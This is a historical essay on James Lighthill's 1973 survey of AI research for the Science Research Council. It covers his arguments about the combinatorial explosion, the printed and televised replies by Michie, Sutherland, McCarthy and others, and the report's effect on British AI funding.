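# The 1973 Lighthill Report and its use in arguments about AI hype and AI winters

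## What Lighthill's report argued

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research by the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He completed it in July 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science in Britain, and the SRC published it in 1973 in a volume with four replies by other scientists. Lighthill concluded that work towards general-purpose machine intelligence had failed, and that even the more successful parts of the field had delivered much less than their researchers once promised. Later writers cite the report as a warning about hype and as a cause of the first "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. Lighthill's argument was more specific than short summaries of it suggest.

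### AI research around 1970

AI in the early 1970s was a small field with a high reputation. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, worked in it, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. All four favoured the symbolic approach, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to coded rules of logic. A typical program started with a description of a situation, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and a list of permitted moves, then tried sequences of moves until one reached a goal. Theorem-proving programs similarly started with axioms and applied rules of inference until they reached the statement to be proved.

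Researchers tested these programs on chess, draughts, puzzles, and simulated tables of coloured toy blocks. The computers of the time could not handle much more. Some researchers also thought such simple settings were an advantage, since the programmer could work on the interesting part of a problem and ignore incidental details.

The leaders of the field expected these methods to produce rapid progress. Herbert Simon, a Turing Award winner, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, warns against reading the 1960 prediction too literally, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services, some manual work and some kinds of problem solving. That qualification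 seems to be more about which jobs people would hold than about what machines could do. Simon also expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Some of the more extreme quotations from the period are unreliable. Minsky, for example, denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Researchers also disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27 per cent expected adult human-level systems within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later than that.

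### An outsider's review

In September 1971 the chairman of the SRC, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an assessment of AI covering "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*). The council had a growing pile of grant applications in the area and wanted the review to help it decide them, according to the Stanford AI pioneer McCarthy in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. The SRC said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*), though how independent the review was is disputed.

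Lighthill was new to AI but had long experience in applied mathematics and engineering research. Born in 1924, he worked on supersonic flight during the Second World War and became professor of applied mathematics at Manchester at 26. There he founded aeroacoustics, the theory of how moving air generates sound, which helped engineers make jet engines quieter. From 1959 to 1964 he ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, which had 8,000 staff. He then studied the fluid mechanics of living things, such as how blood flows, fish swim and birds fly, and in 1969 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge.

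Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that his was the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading, talking and exchanging letters. Agar (2020), a historian who drew on Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?*, puts the working time at thirty-nine whole days. Lighthill listed fifty-one people whose work or comments he had used, including Minsky, McCarthy and Donald Michie, the founder of machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. But he cited almost no individual papers, so readers can seldom trace his verdicts to the evidence for them.

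### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motives. Category A, for "Advanced Automation", covers machines that replace people in specific tasks. His examples include reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating between languages, assembling products, guiding missiles, proving theorems and working out the structure of chemical compounds. He saw this work as an extension of ordinary automation and proposed to judge it by the same criteria, which in practice meant by whether it outperformed conventional engineering.

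Category C covers computer models of the central nervous system. A researcher might simulate a network of nerve cells to test a hypothesis about the cerebellar cortex, or model how people remember images, recognise patterns or process sentences. The aim is knowledge for its own sake, and researchers judge a model by comparing it with experimental data.

Category B falls between these two. The letter stands for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots", and Lighthill used "robot" unusually broadly, to mean any automatic device that mimics some range of human functions without replacing people in useful work. By this definition, a chess program and a program that converses about toy blocks are both robots. The functions he had in mind were coordination of eye and hand, analysis of visual scenes, use of language and common-sense problem solving. Each robot performed them within a limited "universe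 of discourse", such as a chessboard or a table top.

Lighthill thought automation and modelling of the nervous system had little to do with each other. Automation is closely related to computer science and control engineering, and modelling of the nervous system to psychology and neurobiology. Researchers in both use words like "learning" and "pattern recognition", but making a machine recognise patterns for a factory need not resemble finding out how the brain does it. If AI consisted only of these two fields, he argued, they could have separate funding and departments. Only a successful bridge between them, which category B (robot-building) was meant to provide, would justify treating AI as one subject. He therefore judged robot-building by what it contributed to the other two fields. His definition gave it no scientific aim of its own, and his critics attacked him for this.

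Lighthill also wondered why so many people enjoyed the work. Part of his answer was that building robots might compensate men for being unable to bear children. He called this hypothesis highly uncertain, but supported it by observing that robots play games and build towers of bricks, as children do.

Agar points out that Lighthill's three-part map had a precedent. In an earlier survey of computing for the SRC, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation and advanced computer science at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. But Michie's bridge represented communication between the two ends, and he placed machine intelligence at the automation end, whereas Lighthill put a whole body of research on the bridge and asked whether the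 bridge could support it.

### The combinatorial explosion

Writing "as a mathematician", Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to reckon with the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program's knowledge base, the store of facts and rules it draws on, gets larger, the number of ways to group its contents grows far faster. He described this as an obstacle to any self-organising system with a large knowledge base.

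Lighthill gave no figures, but an example shows how quickly the number of combinations grows. Suppose a program has to find which five items in its knowledge base together answer a question. The number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* is *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!). With 100 items there are about 75 million groups of five, and with 1,000 items there are about 8.25 trillion, roughly 110,000 times as many. If the relevant group can be of any size, there are 2^*n* possible groups, and each additional item doubles that number.

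Searching through moves has the same problem. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, there are *b*^*d* end points to examine. If a typical chess position has 35 legal moves, looking four moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, gives about 1.5 million end points, and looking six ahead gives about 1.8 billion. A computer would need to be 35 times faster to search one move further in the same time. A tenfold increase in speed gains only log 10 / log 35, or roughly two thirds of a move, and a thousandfold increase gains slightly less than two moves.

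For this reason Lighthill did not expect better hardware to make general methods work. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work a problem requires, soon made this concern more precise. According to Communications of the ACM, when AI researchers applied it to their own test problems, they kept finding that the important ones were NP-complete or worse. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. These results concern the hardest cases, so a method may still do well on some problems and badly on others.

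A program can avoid searching every option by using a heuristic, a rule or estimate that steers the search towards promising ones. If a chess heuristic leaves only six moves to consider in each position, looking six moves ahead produces 46,656 end points instead of 1.8 billion. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, and held that nothing else did, but he credited their success to the people who supplied the knowledge behind them. Chess programs of 1972 chose their moves with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up many features with different weights. People had devised the features and weights from their own knowledge of the game. Similarly, a program searching a network of possible states needed a human estimate of how near each state lay to the goal. "The 'intelligence' contribution is human", he wrote, and he saw the computer's contribution as speed, reliability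 and obedience.

Lighthill argued that general methods need little human knowledge but fail because of the combinatorial explosion. Methods that use a lot of human knowledge succeed, but only in the domain that knowledge covers. A program with enough knowledge for many domains would have to search a very large knowledge base, which would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

A machine that acquired its own knowledge might escape the combinatorial explosion, so learning is the central question, but Lighthill wrote little about it. He stated that learning techniques in speech recognition looked feasible only for a vocabulary about as small as the ten digits, and that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess. Both statements described practice in 1972. Apart from a brief appeal to the explosion, he gave no argument that machines could not learn heuristics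 for themselves.

### The evidence, category by category

Lighthill held advanced automation to the standard of conventional control engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system for large aircraft that outperformed human pilots, with a certified failure rate below one in ten million. By that standard, he argued, AI's pattern recognition was not yet competitive. Printed characters had proved surprisingly hard to recognise, and handwriting looked "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and he called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Machine translation was the most notorious case, because enormous spending had produced very little of use, as an official American review had already found in 1966.

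Theorem proving had also disappointed. Logicians had shown that in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, every valid statement has a proof, so a program that keeps generating proofs will eventually find the right one. This encouraged great optimism in the 1950s and early 1960s, but the number of candidate proofs can grow so quickly that the search takes a very long time. By 1972 the researchers most involved had turned to heuristics.

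Lighthill's favourite success was DENDRAL, a program for chemists. It took a compound's empirical formula and data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses. From these it produced a list of possible molecular structures in order of plausibility. Lighthill credited its performance to its makers' careful study of the relation between chemical structures and mass spectra. He saw DENDRAL as confirming the general pattern that automation succeeded when people built detailed knowledge of the problem into the program. He also credited AI with useful by-products, notably programming languages that manage computer memory automatically or back up and try another route when one fails.

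Lighthill was fairly positive about computer modelling of the nervous system. He wrote that it had helped psychologists rule out theories that could not be made to work, though it had produced no sudden breakthrough. He thought the best work came from experimenters who knew their data and had learned to program. He added that some of the most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex had been made without computer modelling.

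The report is harshest about robot-building. Programs needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. Engineering hand-eye coordination had proved "repellingly formidable", even to the standard an octopus can learn, which is well below human level. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. After about twenty-five years of effort, with computer manufacturers eager for the publicity of a success, the best chess programs played at "experienced amateur" level, about that of an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. Lighthill found these results "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose programs, a goal that seemed to him "as remote as ever".

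Lighthill relied heavily on testimony in this part of his report. He wrote that most workers in the field admitted to disappointment, and some to having once held "very naive" ideas about robots. He contrasted this with letters in which respected scientists still predicted an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines surpassing human intelligence by 2000. The letters show that scientists did make the kind of predictions he criticized. The admissions are harder to assess because he named no one, but his doubts about a general machine in the near future were not unusual. Nearly three quarters of respondents to the 1972 survey thought human-level systems were more than twenty years away.

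### The case of SHRDLU

Lighthill devoted a postscript to a recent result that challenged his verdict on robot-building. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table. It carried out instructions to stack the blocks, queried impossible or ambiguous instructions, and answered questions about the blocks' present and past arrangement. Some researchers told Lighthill that they had shared his pessimism until they read Winograd's thesis.

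Lighthill admired the thesis and called it a pleasure to read in a literature he otherwise found turgid. But he found it discouraging that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just sufficient for a slow conversation about a few blocks. The program could resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about its world because that world was so small. He expected the combinatorial explosion to work "violently" against the same methods in a much wider universe of discourse.

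He then counted the program's main contribution under category C, as a lesson in how people process language, even though he had conceded that the program could properly be described as a robot. Agar reads the postscript as accepting SHRDLU as successful bridge work whose best future lay in the study of the mind. The scaling argument is serious and does not depend on how he categorized the work. The way he assigned credit is more troubling, because bridge work will always look like a failure if its successes are credited to one of the fields it connects.

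### What he forecast and what he recommended

Lighthill expected AI to split up over the next twenty-five years, a process he called "fission". Automation would specialise and join the industries it served, as computer-aided design had already begun to do. He cited a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly as a promising example. Computer models of the nervous system would merge into psychology and neurobiology. Robot-building would keep falling short of its grander aims and lose prestige and eventually funding, while its more useful projects moved into one of the other two categories.

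This forecast about how research would organise itself extends only to the end of the twentieth century, because Lighthill regarded speculation beyond that as too uncertain to mention or to use in any present decision. He suggested that software might never reproduce the brain's powers of self-organisation, but he did not try to prove it. Citing him for the view that general machine intelligence is impossible goes beyond the text.

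Contrary to one view of the report, Lighthill's published survey does not call on the government to stop funding AI, although Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result of it. Lighthill said he was making no "detailed costed recommendations", left decisions on projects to the SRC's boards and committees, and urged the council to compare several informed views of the field before acting. He also predicted substantial progress in parts of automation and in modelling the nervous system, which suggests he did not want to close down that research.

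There is more support for a narrower reading, that Lighthill wanted money withheld only from robot-building. Communications of the ACM describes him as opposed to funding the ambitious work meant to unite the other two kinds. A council member could easily have read the report that way, because Lighthill found it hard to identify good reasons for putting resources into robot-building and forecast a decline in its funding. However, he noted that the printed version leaves out all his specific comments on British research, so it cannot show what he advised the SRC about the laboratories whose grants were at stake.

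## How AI researchers answered in print and on television

The SRC printed Lighthill's survey in April 1973 together with replies by four scientists. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, and Donald Michie of Edinburgh rejected his verdict on robot-building (category B). Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh's Theoretical Psychology Unit, disagreed with him on one point. Roger Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, basically agreed with him. John McCarthy of Stanford responded later, first on television and then in a 1974 review.

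### The case for basic research

Lighthill had judged robot-building (category B) by what it gave to automation (category A) and to models of the nervous system (category C). In *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Sutherland kept the three letters but made B stand for "Basic". He wrote that this research aims to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and work out general principles. A researcher doing this need not care whether a mechanism is the cheapest way to do a job or whether any animal uses it. For example, people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A psychologist modelling the mind has to reproduce that limit, but someone studying intelligence in general can ignore it as an accident of the human brain.

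Sutherland then argued that if the SRC funded only the other two categories, both would run short of new concepts and trained people. He reasoned that engineers have to find the most economical solution, which is often a dull one. For example, a plane can land by following a beam, with none of a pilot's intelligence. Engineers under that pressure seldom have time to develop general-purpose programming languages, and their problems need too much specialist knowledge to make good training exercises. Psychologists can study only the mechanisms that existing creatures have.

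Much of his evidence concerned the origins of ideas. He said basic research had produced almost all of the list-processing languages, which Lighthill had praised, as well as ideas about networks of concepts that psychologists had begun to apply to people. He also denied that SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, was an isolated success. Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B, including the programming language PLANNER.

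Needham disputed this history. Sutherland had described it as a recent insight of AI that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning. Needham had met the idea sixteen years earlier in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. He thought AI researchers had packaged many programming techniques attractively but had not invented all of them, and that spin-offs could not justify category B. This is a good answer to the argument from spin-offs, but it does not address Sutherland's main claim, because a general study of intelligence could be worth doing even if other people had invented all the programming techniques it used.

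Michie called the missing subject "Intelligence Theory", meaning the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they occur. He thought Lighthill had mistaken a piece of laboratory equipment for a field of research. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about airflow, but nobody would describe "Building Wind-tunnels" as the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. The bridge is aerodynamics, and robots are similarly used to test theories of intelligence. The comparison suited Lighthill, who had worked on both aircraft and animal flight. However, aerodynamics already had equations that predicted much of what happened in the tunnel. Michie admitted that the equivalent science in AI was at a "primitive stage", so his comparison mostly describes a science that AI researchers still hoped to develop.

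Sutherland gave a more concrete reason to build robots. A person who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done much of the work of seeing it. A machine that takes its input directly from the world gets no such help. Researchers appreciated how messy real images are only when they tried to process them. Such images don't show every edge as a line, and they contain lines that don't correspond to any edge. A program may have to work out which solid shape is most plausible, then return to the raw image to look for an edge it missed.

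McCarthy made the fullest argument that a general science of intelligence is possible. He complained that Lighthill's categories left out what should be AI's main scientific activity, studying information and problem solving apart from both applications and biology. He thought there was something to study because animals, people and machines all act in the same kind of world, where objects move about and actions have partly known effects, and because the process of solving a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so a researcher can learn about looking ahead from a chess program that is neither useful nor a model of the brain.

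McCarthy also used chess to give a fair example of what people can learn by building programs. Lighthill had written that a chess program's human knowledge lay in the formula that scores positions. McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experience showed that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered even more. Programs usually went wrong because they had never looked at the right line. This corrects Lighthill on a point of fact, but it also partly supports him, since choosing the right lines takes knowledge of chess.

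### Programs as theories of the mind

Longuet-Higgins defended AI for a different reason. He accepted Lighthill's criticisms of AI as technology, including the doubts about robots, but thought its main scientific value lay in what it could reveal about human thought. A psychologist who explains vision or memory in words can leave gaps without noticing them, whereas the defects of a theory written as a program become apparent as soon as the program runs. He thought programs were the only medium then available for stating sufficiently sophisticated theories of how people represent and use knowledge.

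Longuet-Higgins disagreed with Lighthill only over the phrase "central nervous system", which suggested that the anatomy of the brain mattered more than the processes it carries out. An engineer can inspect a computer's circuits, but also has to know its software to understand what the computer is doing. Longuet-Higgins predicted that for some time the most valuable AI work would be programs expressing abstract theories of abilities such as language and vision, rather than mathematical models of the brain. He grouped the relevant parts of mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology under the name "cognitive science", a term he is often credited with coining in this reply.

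A program that runs shows that a theory is complete enough to produce some behaviour, but only experiments on people can show that they produce it in the same way. This defence therefore makes AI answerable to psychology, much as Lighthill wanted. Longuet-Higgins did have some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research, because the same general problems recurred in many areas. Discovering a theorem, following a conversation at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to him to require combining a wide range of knowledge almost instantly.

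### Lighthill's sources and the state of British research

Michie also attacked how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. He wrote that five leading American researchers, McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson, Raphael and Robinson, "were not in fact consulted", although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. All five appear in Lighthill's list of names. Michie explained this by saying that Lighthill had read their work without asking for their opinions.

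The report's wording allows for this, since its list covers published work as well as comments. Lighthill's papers also support Michie. The people Agar identifies from the plan of the inquiry and the rough notes of replies all worked in Britain, at places such as Essex, Bristol, Keele and the General Post Office. The notes may be incomplete, and Lighthill may have written to Americans too, but the notes make it risky to treat the list as a record of whom he interviewed. Michie also asked why Lighthill had not requested to see the experimental robotics when he visited Edinburgh.

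Sutherland rated British research much lower than Michie did. He judged much of it to be about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and thought Britain had too few first-class researchers for the SRC to spend about £1 million profitably at once. He recommended sending young scientists to train in America and generously supporting any individual in Britain who could make a real contribution for five to seven years. Michie wanted this assessment "vigorously challenged", but he left that to outsiders because he had founded the longest-established British group, and pointed to a favourable report on his unit by Nilsson. Both men thought British researchers needed an American computer, the PDP-10, because without one they could not readily use new programs from American laboratories.

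### The combinatorial explosion and alpha-beta pruning

Sutherland thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against category B. He and McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about it for years. McCarthy added that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing the explosion, whereas Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human knowledge about a type of problem.

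Michie's list of the field's results included one such device, alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip moves that cannot change its decision. Suppose a chess program has 35 possible moves and its opponent has 35 replies to each. The program scores positions from its own point of view, so it picks the move that leads to the highest score, assuming the opponent will pick the reply that leads to the lowest.

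The program starts with one of its moves, checks all 35 replies and finds that the opponent's best reply leaves the program with a score of 3. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it checks leaves it with a score of 1. The second move can therefore score no more than 1, which is worse than 3, so the program rejects it without checking the other 34 replies. If the same thing happens with every later move, the program checks 35 positions for the first move and one for each of the remaining 34. That makes 69 positions instead of 1,225, and the program still finds a move as good as the one a full search would choose.

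Alpha-beta pruning saves more work as the search gets deeper. A search that looks *d* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, has *b*^*d* end positions if there are *b* choices at each turn. When *d* is even, pruning with ideal move ordering has to check only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 of them. With 35 choices and eight half-moves, that reduces about 2.25 trillion end positions to about 3 million. A full search of 3 million positions would reach only slightly more than four half-moves, so pruning lets a program look about twice as deep for the same work.

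This answers the charge that AI researchers had no general way to reduce the explosion, but it does not remove it. Looking ten half-moves ahead instead of eight still means examining 35 times as many positions, or about 105 million. The calculation also assumes that the program examines the best moves first. With the worst possible ordering, it skips nothing. Ordering moves well requires some knowledge of which ones are good before the program searches them. In the programs Lighthill examined, people supplied that kind of knowledge.

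Needham's example of a general principle has the same limitation. He cited a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about finding the shortest route through a network using an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate is never too high, their method always finds a shortest route. The theorem applies to mazes, puzzles and road maps, but someone has to supply a suitable estimate for each. Needham thought there were few more such principles to find, but he considered it wrong to deny that any existed.

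A program that could develop its own heuristics would directly answer Lighthill's objection. Sutherland agreed that creating one was among the problems facing the field, and acknowledged that "no solution is in sight". McCarthy thought researchers had to find better ways of representing knowledge in a computer before machines could make much progress in acquiring it. Both men therefore accepted much of Lighthill's description of existing programs, but Sutherland rejected his forecast. He wrote that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion in systems with very large stores of knowledge, and he regarded Lighthill's pessimism as almost an act of faith.

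McCarthy made a similar point about Lighthill's comparison with automatic landing. Conventional engineering worked for aircraft because radio signals gave the plane's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows and potholes would need AI. Success in ordinary automation therefore did not make AI unnecessary, although McCarthy admitted that AI techniques were nowhere near ready for such hard problems.

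### The debate at the Royal Institution

The argument reached television in *Controversy*, a series that the BBC and the Royal Institution, a London centre for public science lectures, staged from 1971 to 1975. In each programme, a speaker defended a contentious thesis before a panel of opponents and an audience that could take part (Cole, 2017). Lighthill's programme was titled "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage". George Porter, the chemist who directed the Royal Institution, chaired it, and Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception at Bristol.

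Accounts differ on the date of the programme. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), the page that accompanies Edinburgh's copy of the recording, gives June 1973, while other accounts give 9 May. McCarthy's notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), have a file date of 22 June. He could have saved the file again after the event, but the notes read like a plan for an argument he had yet to make, which is evidence against a 9 May recording. They do not establish when the BBC broadcast it.

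Lighthill spoke first. He accused AI researchers of oversimplifying complex problems and of having too little to show after twenty years, according to Maize's *How to fail and be successful*, a secondary account that wrongly places Gregory at Edinburgh. Michie's evidence included Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, which used television cameras and a mechanical gripper above a movable table. Freddy could pick out the parts of a wooden toy from a jumbled heap and assemble them.

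Freddy was an awkward case for the motion because it combined vision, planning and handling of objects, a line of research that Lighthill's report had described as discouraging. But the report also predicted that robots aimed at practical tasks such as assembly would become part of automation, so Lighthill could welcome Freddy and still maintain that a general-purpose robot was a mirage. Michie cared less about the toy Freddy assembled than about the methods researchers developed to get a machine to assemble it. Both men could accept everything Freddy did, so a demonstration could not settle their disagreement.

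The wording of the motion favoured Lighthill, since someone could doubt that general-purpose robots were coming soon and still think basic AI research worthwhile. McCarthy planned to argue about the research instead. He wrote in his notes that, to refute Lighthill, he should only have to show that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms, such as searching and learning, and experiments worth doing to answer them. As part of this case, he defended the use of simple test problems. He quoted the Soviet mathematician Kronrod's description of chess as the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly, and asked whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants". In response to the suggestion that men build robots because they cannot bear children, he wrote that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a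 hydrodynamicist assess AI.

The same notes contain a section on legitimate complaints about AI, which McCarthy expanded in his review. He thought too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something no machine had done before, without explaining how the program worked or what it showed about intelligence. He added that some had invented general schemes for problem solving, believed that any knowledge would fit into them, and published predictions that failed when the schemes proved inadequate. McCarthy judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, progressing faster than most social sciences but more slowly than many physical sciences.

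These admissions brought McCarthy close to Lighthill's view of the field's record, but the two still disagreed about whether there is a general science of intelligence to study apart from any application. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, still described the work Lighthill had called a bridge as the "living head and body" of AI. In 1973, the best evidence for such a science was a few results, like alpha-beta pruning, that applied to many problems. McCarthy expected more of them once researchers understood how to represent knowledge. Lighthill thought that success depended mostly on knowledge specific to each problem. If so, chemists, engineers and psychologists would make better progress by studying their own problems.

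## Why the report was commissioned and what happened to funding

Edinburgh's Freddy robot project lost its support in February 1973, according to Michie, two months before the SRC published Lighthill's report. The report may still have influenced the decision, because it had circulated inside government since the previous year. But the timing raises the question of whether Lighthill changed the SRC's policy or supplied reasons for a policy that its chairman, Brian Flowers, already favoured.

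### The trouble at Edinburgh

Edinburgh was the most important centre of AI research in Britain, and its senior scientists disagreed about what AI was for. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, who had come from Cambridge to join him, wanted to use computers to understand the mind. Howe (2007) writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that these disagreements marred the collaboration from the start. According to Bushell, they also fell out over who should do the administration and who could use the computers. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university then turned the department into a school with several departments under a steering committee, but the quarrels continued.

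Howe says that the SRC learned of the discord and so asked Lighthill to review the field. Howe was well placed to know, since he took over Gregory's group and later ran the whole department, but he cites no document for the connection. Lighthill's introduction gives a more routine reason, the growing number of grant applications. Bushell adds that Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for expensive American computers and that the SRC seems to have worried about the cost. These explanations are compatible, since the council had good reason to want advice if the field was asking for a lot of money while staff at its leading laboratory were quarrelling.

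Michie also had critics elsewhere in the university. Fleck (1982), in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, a sociological study of the field, points out that AI at Edinburgh had a concentration of talent, a great deal of publicity and much more research than teaching. This attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Lighthill may have heard some of it. In February 1972, two days after writing to Michie, he wrote to Alan Cook, an Edinburgh professor who was about to move to Cambridge, Lighthill's own university. Agar suggests that Cook's departure could have made him particularly frank in briefing Lighthill.

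### What Flowers wanted

Flowers, the SRC's chairman, mentioned "plausible charlatans" in his letter of 20 September 1971 commissioning the review. Agar, who studied the letter in Lighthill's papers, concludes that the SRC gave an apparently independent report a "preliminary steer". The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, claiming that the specific purpose of the commission was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But the only work he cites in that passage is Agar's, which makes the weaker claim. The phrase "plausible charlatans" shows that Flowers had suspicions, though it is not an instruction to close a particular laboratory.

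Michie objected to how the report was commissioned. The SRC's own Computing Science Committee had reviewed computing research, and its June 1972 report recommended more support for three long-range topics, including machine intelligence. According to Michie, Flowers read that review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. Michie contrasted this with the 1966 American review of machine translation, which the research director of Bell Laboratories carried out with a committee of specialists. Lighthill worked alone and charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in total.

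Michie also maintained that Lighthill's report never went to the SRC's governing Council, which therefore remained formally committed to expanding machine intelligence. Agar complicates this claim with a find from Michie's own papers, the first thirty-five pages of a submission Flowers made to the SRC, which a contact had sent to Michie. The submission may have gone to one of the SRC's boards rather than to the Council, so both accounts could be right.

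If Michie is right about the June review, Lighthill's report did more than justify a settled policy. The SRC's specialists wanted to spend more on machine intelligence, and the report gave Flowers an eminent scientist's authority for overruling them. Flowers may have known what conclusion he wanted, but others at the SRC still needed persuading.

Some of what Flowers did next is also evidence against the idea that he wanted only a pretext. In the spring of 1972 he planned to chair a group that would include Sutherland as well as Lighthill and Needham. The SRC then printed Sutherland's and Michie's objections alongside the report. On balance, the documents show that Flowers had doubts about AI and let Lighthill know it, but not that he had already decided to withdraw Michie's funding.

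### Why Lighthill needed little steering

Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill followed this principle in his own work, delaying his 1952 paper on aeroacoustics for sixteen months to rewrite it so that designers of aircraft engines would understand it. In 1966 he sat on a panel reviewing Culham, Britain's nuclear fusion laboratory, and he and Frank Jones of the electronics company Mullard wrote a minority report opposing its expensive research programme.

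This principle helps to explain his verdicts on AI. He could admire DENDRAL because a problem in chemistry had shaped every part of it, which was not true of general problem-solving programs. He also had some relevant experience from chairing the steering committee of a research unit for computer mapping. He cited the unit's work in his AI report as evidence that even organising geographical data took quite specialised techniques.

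But a preference for practical research cannot fully explain why Lighthill was harder on Michie than on Longuet-Higgins, because Michie worked more closely with industry. Fleck describes Michie's "rather swashbuckling style" of running large team projects with possible industrial applications. In 1969 Michie and Howe also set up a company to sell POP-2, a programming language developed at Edinburgh. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this side of Michie's work and, if so, whether he ignored it.

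Lighthill's later statements suggest that he objected specifically to mixing engineering with the study of the brain. In a 1986 interview quoted by Michie, he said he had wanted to damp down enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists so that each group could develop in its own way. In a letter of November 1982, he complained about people who wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences, which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was not. He made both statements at least ten years after the report, and hindsight may have sharpened them, but they are consistent with how he divided the field in 1972.

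### British AI after the report

After 1973 the SRC funded automation (category A) and models of the nervous system (category C) separately. The division suited its existing structure, in which a computing committee reported to the Engineering Board and a biological one to the Science Board. Neither committee was clearly responsible for research meant to connect the two categories.

American researchers tried to persuade the council to change its policy. On 16 May 1973 Nilsson and ten others from SRI (a research institute in California), Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers, and Charles Rosen of SRI wrote to him two weeks later. Another letter, in December, cited a planned Mars "crawler" as a practical example of robot-building (category B). The letters had no effect on the policy.

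At Edinburgh, the university itself made the decisive changes. It appointed a committee under Norman Feather, which consulted people inside and outside the university and reported in 1974. According to Howe, the committee wanted AI research to continue but proposed replacing the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, became the department's first head. Michie went to a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex.

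Lighthill later took some of the credit for this arrangement, writing in his 1982 letter that the atmosphere his report created had allowed Edinburgh's main AI work to proceed "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines". He added that the university's principal, John Burnett, and a former principal, Michael Swann, agreed. The letter is good evidence that by 1982 he thought Edinburgh was better off with Michie sidelined, but much weaker evidence that this had been the purpose of the review.

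Michie remembered the period as a collapse, and wrote that the loss of funding forced trained researchers to go abroad, with the most gifted the most likely to leave. He gave no figures, and AI research at Edinburgh did not stop. David Warren developed the Edinburgh version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which later influenced Japan's national computing programme. Alan Bundy worked on programs that reason about how to search for a solution to a mathematical problem, which was close to the difficulty Lighthill had stressed. The department also began teaching undergraduates in 1974.

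Even the robotics work continued in some form. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates the second version of Freddy to 1973–1976, which is hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown in February 1973. Members of the team later developed RAPT, a language for instructing robots in terms of the objects they handle instead of their motor movements.

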